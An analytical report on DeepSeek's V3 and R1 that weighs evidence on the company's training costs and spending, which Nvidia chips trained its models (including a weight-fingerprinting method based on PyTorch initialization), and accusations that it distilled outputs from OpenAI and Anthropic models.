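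Three companies are a weak basis for conclusions about DeepSeek. Two are in the sample because they went public, and the third because Epoch AI had already studied it. Their shares differ by more than a factor of two, and each covers about one year, so a single large model can change the result. DeepSeek could plausibly fall outside the range in either direction. It developed several parts of V3's design itself, which takes many experiments. But Denain and Wu pointed out that a company behind the leaders can skip experiments by learning from the leaders' work, including by training on their models' outputs. This idea fits MiniMax's higher share but not Z.ai's.

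The ratios also cover all the models a company released in a year. DeepSeek released V2 and V2.5 in 2024 too, so the table estimates only V3's share of the research, and the company's total for the year would have been larger.

### DeepSeek's spending in 2025 and 2026

Until 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors that it had to show its accounts to. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported that the company closed its first external funding round that June. In August, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* published financial figures, citing two people with knowledge of the company's finances.

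DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to details 张 relayed in the Chinese media report *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. These sums cover renting servers and buying chips and other computing equipment. 智东西 noted in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) that DeepSeek had not replied to a request for comment.

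The 11 billion yuan is about $1.6 billion, which coincidentally matches SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate for servers. DeepSeek spent the money more than a year after releasing V3, so the newer figure can't confirm the older one.

The 2025 figure of 1.2 billion yuan is more useful, though it also comes after V3's training. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, it is about $167 million, a third of Lambert's estimate for a year of operations. That would pay for about 9,500 GPUs for the whole year at $2 per GPU-hour. But the figure includes spending on chips that served customers, and it may leave out hardware that DeepSeek already had or used without paying High-Flyer.

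DeepSeek's reported losses suggest that it did not have the $1.6 billion of servers estimated by SemiAnalysis on its own books. It lost 935 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of roughly 48 million, so its expenses were about 980 million yuan, or $136 million, if it had no other large source of income. Writing off $1.6 billion of servers over four years would add $400 million a year to expenses. If the reported losses are right, either SemiAnalysis overestimated the fleet or much of it belonged to High-Flyer. The second explanation would fit SemiAnalysis's statement that the two companies shared their GPUs.

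A company's loss can also differ from its spending because it records the cost of equipment over time. DeepSeek's revenue and loss for the first seven months of 2026 imply expenses of about 1.2 billion yuan, a ninth of what it spent on infrastructure. 凤凰网科技 therefore warned readers in *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) not to calculate the company's loss from its revenue and infrastructure spending.

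None of these figures covers 2024, when DeepSeek did most of the work on V3. More investors have seen the company's finances since then, because it raised nearly $16 billion in another funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. Listing documents there normally contain three years of accounts, so DeepSeek's may go back to 2024. They could still omit whatever High-Flyer paid for, which only the fund's own purchase records would show. Even complete accounts might not separate spending on V3 from spending on DeepSeek's other projects. For that, outsiders would need the cluster's job records or testimony from engineers who know how many experiments and failed runs came before the released model.

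## Which chips was V3 trained on, and can the weights show it?

DeepSeek's cost table counts hours on H800 chips, and the company reported that V3's cluster had 2,048 of them. Critics suspected that DeepSeek had instead used H100s, which US law has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

The choice of chip matters more for DeepSeek's credibility than for the cost. The H800 and H100 do arithmetic at the same speed, so a run on H100s would have taken about as many GPU hours. But if DeepSeek had obtained chips illegally, it would have had a reason to misreport its hardware, and if it did that, it might also have misreported its GPU hours.

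In November 2026 a researcher published a method for identifying the type of chip a model was trained on from its weights. The result for V3 is consistent with DeepSeek's account, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100.

### When Nvidia could sell each chip to China

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, Gregory Allen (2025), who directs an AI policy centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, told a committee of the House of Representatives how the rules led to the H800 chip.

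Officials had expected the rules to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits. But Nvidia altered A100s it had already made, blowing fuses to slow the links between chips without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800 is the equivalent version of the H100. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs*, citing Reuters, put the H800's chip-to-chip speed at about half that of the H100.

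Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government did not extend the ban to the modified chips until October 2023.

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 |
| H100 | Never |
| A800 and H800 | For about a year, until October 2023 |
| H20 | Still on sale in January 2025 |
| H200 | Since 2026, under US conditions |
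| Blackwell (B200, B300, GB200, GB300) | Only with a US licence, and nobody has reported one |

The H200 entry reflects Washington's decision to loosen its ban on the chip in return for 25% of the sales, as China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) described.

These rules restrict exports, so DeepSeek could lawfully train V3 in 2024 on H800s that Nvidia had sold in 2023. Buying enough of them would not have been difficult. Allen noted that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the H800 was legal to export. V3's 2,048 GPUs would have accounted for less than 1% of that at about $32,000 each, the price implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate of server costs.

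### Claims that DeepSeek had H100s

The best-known claim came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI training-data supplier Scale AI. In January 2025 he told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," and added that the company could not talk about them because of the export controls. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) reported the remark and Elon Musk's endorsement, "Obviously", but neither man offered evidence.

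Wang may have been repeating a garbled version of a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, of which only about 10,000 were H100s. The estimate also included about 10,000 H800s. If the estimate was right, DeepSeek had about five times as many H800s as V3 needed, so it did not need H100s for the run.

McKenna reported that Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, doubted whether DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s. V3's training arithmetic required less than a fifth of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, so the chip was fast enough. Moonshot later said that it had used H800s for Kimi K2, a model of similar design and training compute. That is also a company's own statement, but it weakens Mortonson's case.

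US officials made a more serious accusation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Reuters repeated both statements in a September 2025 story carried by CTV News. In that account, the officials described DeepSeek's access to chips but did not say which ones had trained V3.

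Nvidia had already defended DeepSeek early in 2025, according to the headline of Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. The company was in a good position to know about its own sales, and if its engineers worked with DeepSeek as closely as the House committee later described, they probably knew which chip they were optimising for. But Nvidia had an interest in denying that its chips reached China illegally, and it might not have known about any chips DeepSeek had bought from smugglers.

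DeepSeek could have found such smugglers before it trained V3. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that H100s were moving in large numbers by early 2024. In mid-2024 The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $32,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 3,100, enough for V3's cluster, though smuggled chips presumably cost more. These reports don't show that DeepSeek bought any smuggled chips.

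In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in the supplement to its *Nature* paper that it had used A100s to prepare for R1 with a smaller model. Reuters described this as the first time the company had acknowledged owning them, but An and colleagues had described High-Flyer's A100 cluster more than a year earlier. That cluster dates from 2021, when Nvidia could still sell the A100 to China, so the disclosure is not evidence of an illegal purchase.

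Most of these claims are compatible. DeepSeek reported only which chips it had used for V3, so it could have trained the model on 2,048 H800s while also having access to A100s, H20s and thousands of smuggled H100s.

### Clues in V3's design

Before anyone looked for traces in the weights, the best technical evidence for H800s was how hard DeepSeek had worked to reduce communication between chips. Ben Thompson, an industry analyst, argued that many of its improvements are ideal for chips with slow links. Allen considered this strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and that a model as good as V3 could be trained on them alone, but not proof that DeepSeek used no other chips.

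Some of the improvements are weaker evidence for H800s than they seem. The export rules led Nvidia to slow the links between GPUs within a server, but DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token mainly reduces traffic between servers. A company with H100s would have had the same reason to reduce that traffic.

Two other details fit the H800 better than the H100. DeepSeek avoided splitting the attention part of each layer across several chips, a method that depends on fast links within a server. It also reported that those links were about three times as fast as the network. The H100's links are about twice as fast as the H800's, so the ratio would have been about six. DeepSeek could have made up the ratio, but it would have been odd to design the software around slow links if its chips had fast ones.

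V3's reported training speed isn't evidence that DeepSeek secretly used H100s either. It was 9% higher than the best result Nvidia's engineers published for V3's design on 1,024 H100s, so using H100s instead of H800s would not explain the difference.

### How a chip leaves a pattern in the weights

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the new method on 12 November 2026 in a report for Unemployment Labs. The method relies on how software prepares a model for training.

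Every weight needs a random starting value. PyTorch, the software DePue examined, calculates these values with a generator called Philox, starting from a number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. A GPU divides the job among many threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Each thread gets its own list of numbers, determined by the seed. The threads fill one weight each, in order, and then fill the next weights with the second number on each list.

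Suppose a model has 12 weights. Call the first number on thread A's list A1, the second A2, and so on. A chip with three threads and a chip with four would fill the weights like this:

| Threads | The 12 starting weights, in order |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2, C2, A3, B3, C3, A4, B4, C4 |
| 4 | A1, B1, C1, D1, A2, B2, C2, D2, A3, B3, C3, D3 |

The chips produce the same first three weights but different numbers in every later position, even though they use the same seed. Someone who knows the seed can calculate all the lists and check a later weight. For example, the chip had three threads if the fifth weight equals B2 and four if it equals A2.

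Real GPUs work the same way with far more threads. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), when PyTorch fills a large enough array, it uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores (which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors).

| Chips | Processor cores | Threads | Matching DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H800, H200 | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
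| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

The difference between the layouts is easy to detect in a large array. One of V3's expert matrices has 14.7 million weights. If a 132-core chip and a 148-core chip each filled it in one go from the same seed, only the first 270,336 weights would match, less than 2% of the total.

### Finding the pattern after training

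Training changes most of the starting values but leaves two kinds of trace of them. The clearer one is in the rows of the input table for tokens that never occur in the training text. These rows can keep their starting values almost exactly. Weight decay shrinks every value in a row by the same factor, so it does not hide the pattern.

The other trace is in weights that training did change. Owen quotes the report's description of a "weak but measurable relationship" between their final and starting values. No single weight proves anything, but a slight resemblance across millions of weights is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Statisticians measure this in sigma, the typical size of random variation. For a correlation between two long lists of numbers, the calculation is roughly:

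strength in sigma ≈ correlation × √(number of weights)

A correlation of 0.02 is far too faint to see on a graph, but across the 14.7 million weights of one expert matrix, it would be a match about 77 standard deviations above zero.

DePue did not know the seeds, so he had to search for them. The program tried a seed and a core count, calculated the starting values they would produce, and compared these with the published weights. It did this for about 6 trillion combinations and kept the best. A search that large will find some good matches by accident, and a standard approximation gives the strength of the best one:

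√(2 × ln(6 trillion)) ≈ 7.7 sigma

Unemployment Labs gave about 8 sigma. For the six models that DePue linked to Blackwell, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test in the report reached 20 sigma. DePue also tested each winning combination on weights that the search had not used, because a combination that had won by luck would fail there.

The 49 to 1,385 sigma results do not include V3. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) reproduces a chart from the report in which V3's correlation peaks at 132 cores, V4-Flash's at 148 and Kimi K3's at 152.

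### Testing the method on known hardware

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said publicly what hardware they used, and the results matched for all 24. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the method gave 152 cores, the number in the GB200, which Nvidia says it used for one phase of the model's training.

That is a good record, but 24 correct results out of 24 are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. V3 may also be one of the 24, since DeepSeek had named the chip used to train it. If so, its result can't count both as a test of the method and as a finding. A larger test would be hard to arrange. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a Hugging Face study of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, found that developers often don't disclose their training hardware.

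The method identifies the chip that created the starting weights, but a developer could then train on another type of chip. The test also helps address this weakness. For most of the 24 models, the developer had disclosed the hardware used for training, so if companies often changed chips after creating the starting weights, some of the disclosures should not have matched the fingerprints.

DePue then tried to recreate starting weights on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and compared the output with 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The correlation was above 0.99 in 461 rows, and 445 rows matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. On a GB200, DePue reproduced all 13 rows of Kimi K3 that had survived training.

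AMD's MI300X could produce the same layouts. An engineer can set it to use exactly 148 or 152 of its cores, and DePue confirmed that it then fills an array in the same order as a Blackwell chip. To tell AMD's chips from Nvidia's, he used a calculation in which they give slightly different results. The results differed for 377 of the values in V4-Flash. Owen reported that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither.

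The same test was inconclusive for the other five Blackwell models. Unemployment Labs considered AMD chips very unlikely for them because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in this unusual way. The MI300X is also under US export restrictions, so using it would not have avoided the legal problem.

Other people can check much of this work because DePue published scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, including V3. Jones pointed out that releasing code is not independent replication. Four days after publication, Antipov reported that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings.

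### The result for V3

DePue's method indicates that V3 was trained on chips with 132 cores, which fits DeepSeek's account. The match is some evidence for that account because DeepSeek is unlikely to have planted the pattern in the weights. The company released V3 almost two years before DePue published the method, and a developer who didn't expect anyone to look for such a pattern would have had no reason to fake it.

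The 132-core pattern also points to the SXM module, because Nvidia's card version of the H100 has only 114 cores. That supports the estimate that V3's training used 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak, rather than the 23% that Epoch AI calculated for the card.

But the result cannot settle the argument between DeepSeek and Wang. Nvidia made the H800 by slowing the H100's links to other chips, which don't affect how the chip fills an array. The H800, the H100 SXM and the H200 all have 132 cores and leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs therefore lists V3 as "NVIDIA Hopper" and attributes the claim that the chips were H800s to DeepSeek.

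The report doesn't list the A100 or the H20 among the chips that share V3's fingerprint, and their core counts explain why. An A100 has 108 cores and an H20 has 78. At 2,048 threads per core, they would use 221,184 and 159,744 threads, and neither layout would match V3's.

DeepSeek's reported hours lead to the same conclusion without the fingerprint. They imply an average of 343 trillion operations a second per GPU. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, and its 16-bit peak is 312 trillion. The H20's 8-bit peak is 296 trillion. Neither chip could have done the reported work in the reported time. This argument fails if the reported hours are false, but the fingerprint doesn't depend on them.

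| Chip that created V3's starting weights | Fits the 132-core pattern? |
|---|---|
| H800, as DeepSeek reported | Yes |
| H100 SXM or H200 | Yes |
| H100 or H800 card | No |
| A100 or A800 | No |
| H20 | No |
| Blackwell | No |

Ruling out Blackwell adds little, because Nvidia had only begun to sell those chips around the time DeepSeek released V3.

The fingerprint also can't show how many chips DeepSeek used, because every chip of the same type leaves the same pattern. Unemployment Labs based its estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips on DeepSeek's published token count, not on the fingerprint. It assumed 35% utilisation, which is also what V3's reported hours imply when measured against the chips' 16-bit peak, so the calculation reproduces DeepSeek's own total of about 2.6 million GPU hours. That total works out to 2,000 to 2,500 chips if the run lasted six to eight weeks, but only 1,200 to 1,800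 if it lasted two to three months, the run length the report used for most of the newer models.

The method cannot test R1 either. Allen mentioned reports in Chinese media that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s. But R1 started from V3's base model, so any starting values that survive in its weights come from V3, whatever chips DeepSeek used afterwards. Similarly, DePue found that most of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code still carries the Hopper pattern of an older model, while a small part matches the B200 or B300.

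The search could still help answer the harder question of how long V3's training lasted. Once outsiders know the seed and the core count, they can calculate V3's starting values exactly and measure how much weight decay has shrunk any untouched rows. This may not work, because the 445 rows of V4-Flash that matched bit for bit had not shrunk at all. That suggests DeepSeek exempted them from weight decay, and it may have done the same with V3.

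### DeepSeek's V4 models and Blackwell

When DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro in April 2026, it had faced accusations about Blackwell chips for months. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report by The Information that smugglers had taken such chips from data centres in other countries and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. According to China Money Network, Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched".

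In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, northern China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) also reported that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before releasing the model. The official would not say how the government knew. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

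DePue's results support the official's claim about the type of chip. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, so DeepSeek seems to have had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. If DeepSeek tried to remove signs of these systems, it did not remove this one.

DePue described the evidence more strongly in public than in the report. In a post on X quoted in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), he announced "conclusive forensic evidence" that four Chinese companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. The report treats the fingerprint as support for the view that Blackwell chips also did the training, but not as proof. For V4-Flash, the bit-for-bit matches and the AMD test leave little doubt about which chip created the initial weights. The same chip probably did the training, because a company with Blackwell chips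 would have little reason to use them only for the first step.

The fingerprint does not confirm the smuggling or the site in Inner Mongolia, because a rented chip in Malaysia would leave the same weights as a smuggled one there. A company in China can rent Blackwell chips in a data centre abroad, often in Southeast Asia, and use them remotely. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in the article that China Money Network reposted.

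V4 has little bearing on V3. It makes DeepSeek's use of chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China more plausible, but DeepSeek trained V3 at least 16 months before V4's release, when a legal alternative was available. The fingerprint may be less useful for future models, because a developer can now generate the starting weights on an older chip or change how PyTorch divides the work, and either would hide which chips did the training.

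## Did DeepSeek learn from American models' outputs?

In January 2025, OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. American companies and government agencies have since described a long effort by DeepSeek to collect such outputs, and the company probably did collect them. But most of the published details are about the period after V3 and R1 came out, and nobody outside DeepSeek has shown how much these outputs improved the original two models.

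Proof that DeepSeek trained on American models' outputs would not change the 2.788 million GPU hours, but it would mean that someone else had paid to develop some of V3 and R1's capabilities.

### Where AI-written training text comes from

A company can deliberately distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in many countries. However, OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, as do those of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

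A company can also collect a rival's answers by accident. People began posting ChatGPT's answers on websites soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, so anyone who gathered web pages for training in 2024 also gathered some of those answers.

DeepSeek also trained its models on one another's outputs. The older V2.5 generated some of V3's fine-tuning examples, and an early R1 model helped produce others.

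| Source of the AI-written text | Who paid to develop the model that wrote it | What it means for the cost claim |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model, questioned on purpose | The rival | DeepSeek benefited from spending that none of its own accounts would show |
| Web pages containing AI answers | Mostly OpenAI and other developers | The same kind of benefit, but open to anyone who collects web text |
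| DeepSeek's own earlier models | DeepSeek | Part of the research compute that the cost table leaves out |

### What copied answers would be worth

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a model can gain from a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two ways the team trained the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. It solved 72.6% when the team instead fine-tuned the base model on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1.

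Buying that many examples would not have been very expensive. R1's fine-tuning set has about 4.3 billion tokens. At the $60 per million that OpenAI charged for o1's output, the bill would be:

4.3 billion tokens × $60 per million ≈ $258,000

This is close to the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for all of R1's training. It is only a rough guide, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought it. Ordinary answers were cheaper. If V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples averaged 1,000 tokens, buying them all from GPT-4o would have cost $15,000 at its late-2024 price of $10 per million tokens.

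The larger benefit to DeepSeek would be the research it didn't have to do, which has no obvious price. The best measure is probably what DeepSeek would have spent to get equally good examples another way. Adding OpenAI's whole research budget to V3's cost would overstate the benefit, since OpenAI also used that research to build its own products and a set of answers contains only part of it. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero and then creating R1's fine-tuning data cost $212,000 in computing, but the cost of working out how to do this is unknown.

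Distillation during post-training also can't explain why V3's pre-training was cheap. Even 4.3 billion tokens are only 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion that V3 processed. It can't explain V3-Base's strong test scores against Llama 3.1 405B either, because DeepSeek tested the base model before any post-training. American models could have contributed to those scores only if their outputs were in the pre-training text.

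### What the American companies recorded

When a developer sends questions to a model over the internet, the company running the model can record the account, the payment method, the time and the text. These records can show who asked what, which nobody can learn from a model's weights.

The first public accusations drew on records of this kind. The Financial Times (2025) reported in *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model to train competitor* that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in autumn 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for software developers.

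These reports matter most for V3 and R1, because DeepSeek was working on both models that autumn. They are also the vaguest, since neither company published the number of requests, the questions or the evidence connecting the accounts to DeepSeek.

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to a Reuters story in The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions by disguising where their requests came from, and that employees had developed code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. Bloomberg's account, carried in the Taipei Times (2026), reported that the purpose was to train the next generation of R1. A brief from the think tank FDD, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), also describes the alleged copying as continuing through the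 year after R1's release.

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of software tools |

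DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the total. If every exchange had produced one usable example, they would equal a tenth of V3's fine-tuning set or nearly a fifth of R1's. Even that many could be valuable, since a few thousand good examples can change how a model reasons.

Some of the requests clearly looked like preparation for training. Anthropic described requests for Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This gives a developer worked examples of reasoning even without access to the original model's own reasoning. Other requests had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, and those scores could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning.

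Anthropic attributed the activity to DeepSeek "with high confidence" and traced accounts to specific researchers there. It cited matching payment methods, coordinated timing and information about the requests. This is much better evidence of deliberate collection than any resemblance between models. But Anthropic did not publish the records, the dates of DeepSeek's requests or the name of any DeepSeek model trained on the answers. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek and used the findings to argue for chip export controls, so it had an interest in how people interpreted the findings.

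Request counts alone would not be enough to show that DeepSeek trained on a model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using GPT-4o to judge the safety of answers from several models. One of those tests had 9,330 questions across 50 languages and covered six systems, which makes about 56,000 answers to judge. An outside company looking only at the volume could have mistaken this evaluation for distillation. Evaluation is a less likely explanation for the coordinated accounts and requests for written-out reasoning that Anthropic described.

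Some commentators have used the 2026 disclosures to explain the low cost of the earlier models. Just Security, for example, says they show that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of the Chinese industry in 2026, but applying it to V3 and R1 requires evidence that the collection took place before January 2025. Anthropic's figures are undated, so they don't establish this.

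### V3's claim to be ChatGPT

Within a day or so of V3's release, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. TechCrunch (2024), in *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, found the same in its own tests. It also cited a trial by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer in which V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in 5 of 8 answers. With so few answers, the true rate for that question could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. TechCrunch also reported that V3, when asked about DeepSeek's developer service, gave instructions for OpenAI's.

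This is good evidence that V3's training text contained ChatGPT's answers or a lot of writing about ChatGPT, but outsiders can't tell from it how that text got there. Nothing in a language model separately records who made it, so it gives the name most likely to follow the question. By 2024, the web had far more examples of a chatbot introducing itself as ChatGPT than as DeepSeek.

Other models have misidentified themselves in ways that nobody attributes to distillation. TechCrunch cited Google's Gemini, which had claimed in Chinese to be a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. Google had little reason to copy Baidu's model, and web text in Gemini's training data is a much simpler explanation.

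Arguably, the mistake points slightly towards accidental exposure. A team that secretly bought answers from OpenAI could easily search 1.5 million examples for the word "ChatGPT" and delete it, while cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of web text as thoroughly would be much harder. But teams are sometimes careless, so this is weak evidence too.

### Tests of writing style

In March 2025 researchers at Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, tried to measure how closely DeepSeek's text resembles that of American models. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers to recognise text from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. They accepted a classification only when all three agreed.

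On text from those four families, 99.88% of the method's accepted verdicts were correct, and its false-positive rate was 0.04%. It classified 74.2% of R1's text as OpenAI's.

The low error rate measures how often the method confuses one known family with another, so it does not imply a 99.96% chance that R1 had copied OpenAI. R1 belongs to none of the four families, so the classifiers had no category for its true source. They could only name the most similar family or fail to agree. Attributing R1's text to OpenAI is therefore an error, and the question is what caused it.

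The study's result for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, points to another problem with the method. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of phi-4's text, which Copyleaks took as a sign that the model was independent of the four families. Yet Microsoft trained phi-4 heavily on AI-written text, and its technical report names GPT-4o as the model's teacher. The method therefore found no resemblance to OpenAI's models in phi-4, even though Microsoft had openly described learning from one. It did find a strong resemblance in the model from DeepSeek, which denied copying.

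Suppose the resemblance between R1 and OpenAI's models is real. Its value as evidence of deliberate copying depends on a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the resemblance after deliberate copying / chance of it after accidental exposure)

If web text full of ChatGPT's answers would give a model the same style as often as bought answers would, the ratio is 1 and the test can't distinguish between the two sources. Bitton and colleagues could not estimate the ratio from finished models, because doing so would require models that differ only in the source of their AI-written text.

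Accidental exposure could have been large enough to matter. If one in a thousand tokens of V3's pre-training text came from ChatGPT, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than three times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. A fine-tuning token affects style more than a pre-training token does, so the comparison doesn't show which source would have more influence.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested V3 along with other models. They used prompts designed to make the models contradict themselves about who had built them, and separately compared the models' responses with GPT's. They judged most well-known models to be highly distilled, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

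Their results also suggest a problem with calling this resemblance distillation. Base models scored higher than post-trained models, although developers usually use bought answers in post-training. Similarity already present in a base model could easily come from web text, or from two companies training on the same public documents without either learning from the other.

### DeepSeek's account of its data

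DeepSeek answered the accusation in the revised R1 paper, writing that V3-Base had learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no added synthetic data (text generated by AI for training). But it conceded that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly.

In a separate denial, DeepSeek wrote that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the last part of pre-training, when the learning rate falls. Developers often use their best text at this stage because it has a strong effect on the finished model. The denial does not cover OpenAI-generated text that DeepSeek's web crawler may have collected unintentionally.

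According to the paper, DeepSeek's own models generated the reasoning examples used to train R1. R1-Zero generated the first few thousand, which people and V3 then edited, and a partly trained R1 generated about 600,000 for the next stage. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

That denial doesn't rule out OpenAI output in R1's training. R1's fine-tuning set also has about 178,000 general examples, such as writing tasks and factual questions, some of which came from V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek described how V2.5 wrote answers used to train V3, but didn't disclose everything V2.5 was trained on. If V2.5 was trained on ChatGPT's answers, V3 and R1 could have picked up their style without anyone querying OpenAI's models again.

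The reviewers may have seen some of the data, since *DeepSeek-R1* states that the team gave them its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data as an attachment. The same passage promises a public release, but has "xxx" where the web address should be. Scientific American reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had not published its training data with the paper. The reviewers could have searched the attachment for signs of OpenAI's models, but they would have had trouble recognising a carefully edited answer, and they could not have searched the pre-training text, which was far too large to attach.

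Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". This is a reasonable judgement about what a paper can do, since DeepSeek's account is detailed and consistent and includes a concession that the company could have left out. But the account comes from DeepSeek itself, which has the most to lose.

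### Could R1's method work without copied reasoning?

DeepSeek had no need to copy o1's outputs if reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning in a model that has never seen them. R1-Zero makes this plausible, because it learned only from scores for its own answers and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as described, copied reasoning could have helped it only through the base model.

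DeepSeek tested this possibility with an older base model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B. It chose this model because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so the model could not have been trained on o1's answers. DeepSeek gave the model about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
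| GPT-4o | 9.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct (Alibaba's own post-training) | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero (DeepSeek's reinforcement learning) | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 result is especially useful because Alibaba released the base model before the competition, so the model could not have memorised the problems. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason much better without o1's traces. It doesn't rule out help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already widespread on the web in August 2024. It also doesn't show that V3-Base reached 77.9% by the same means alone, since the model in the experiment had only 7 billion parameters and solved 22.3% of the problems.

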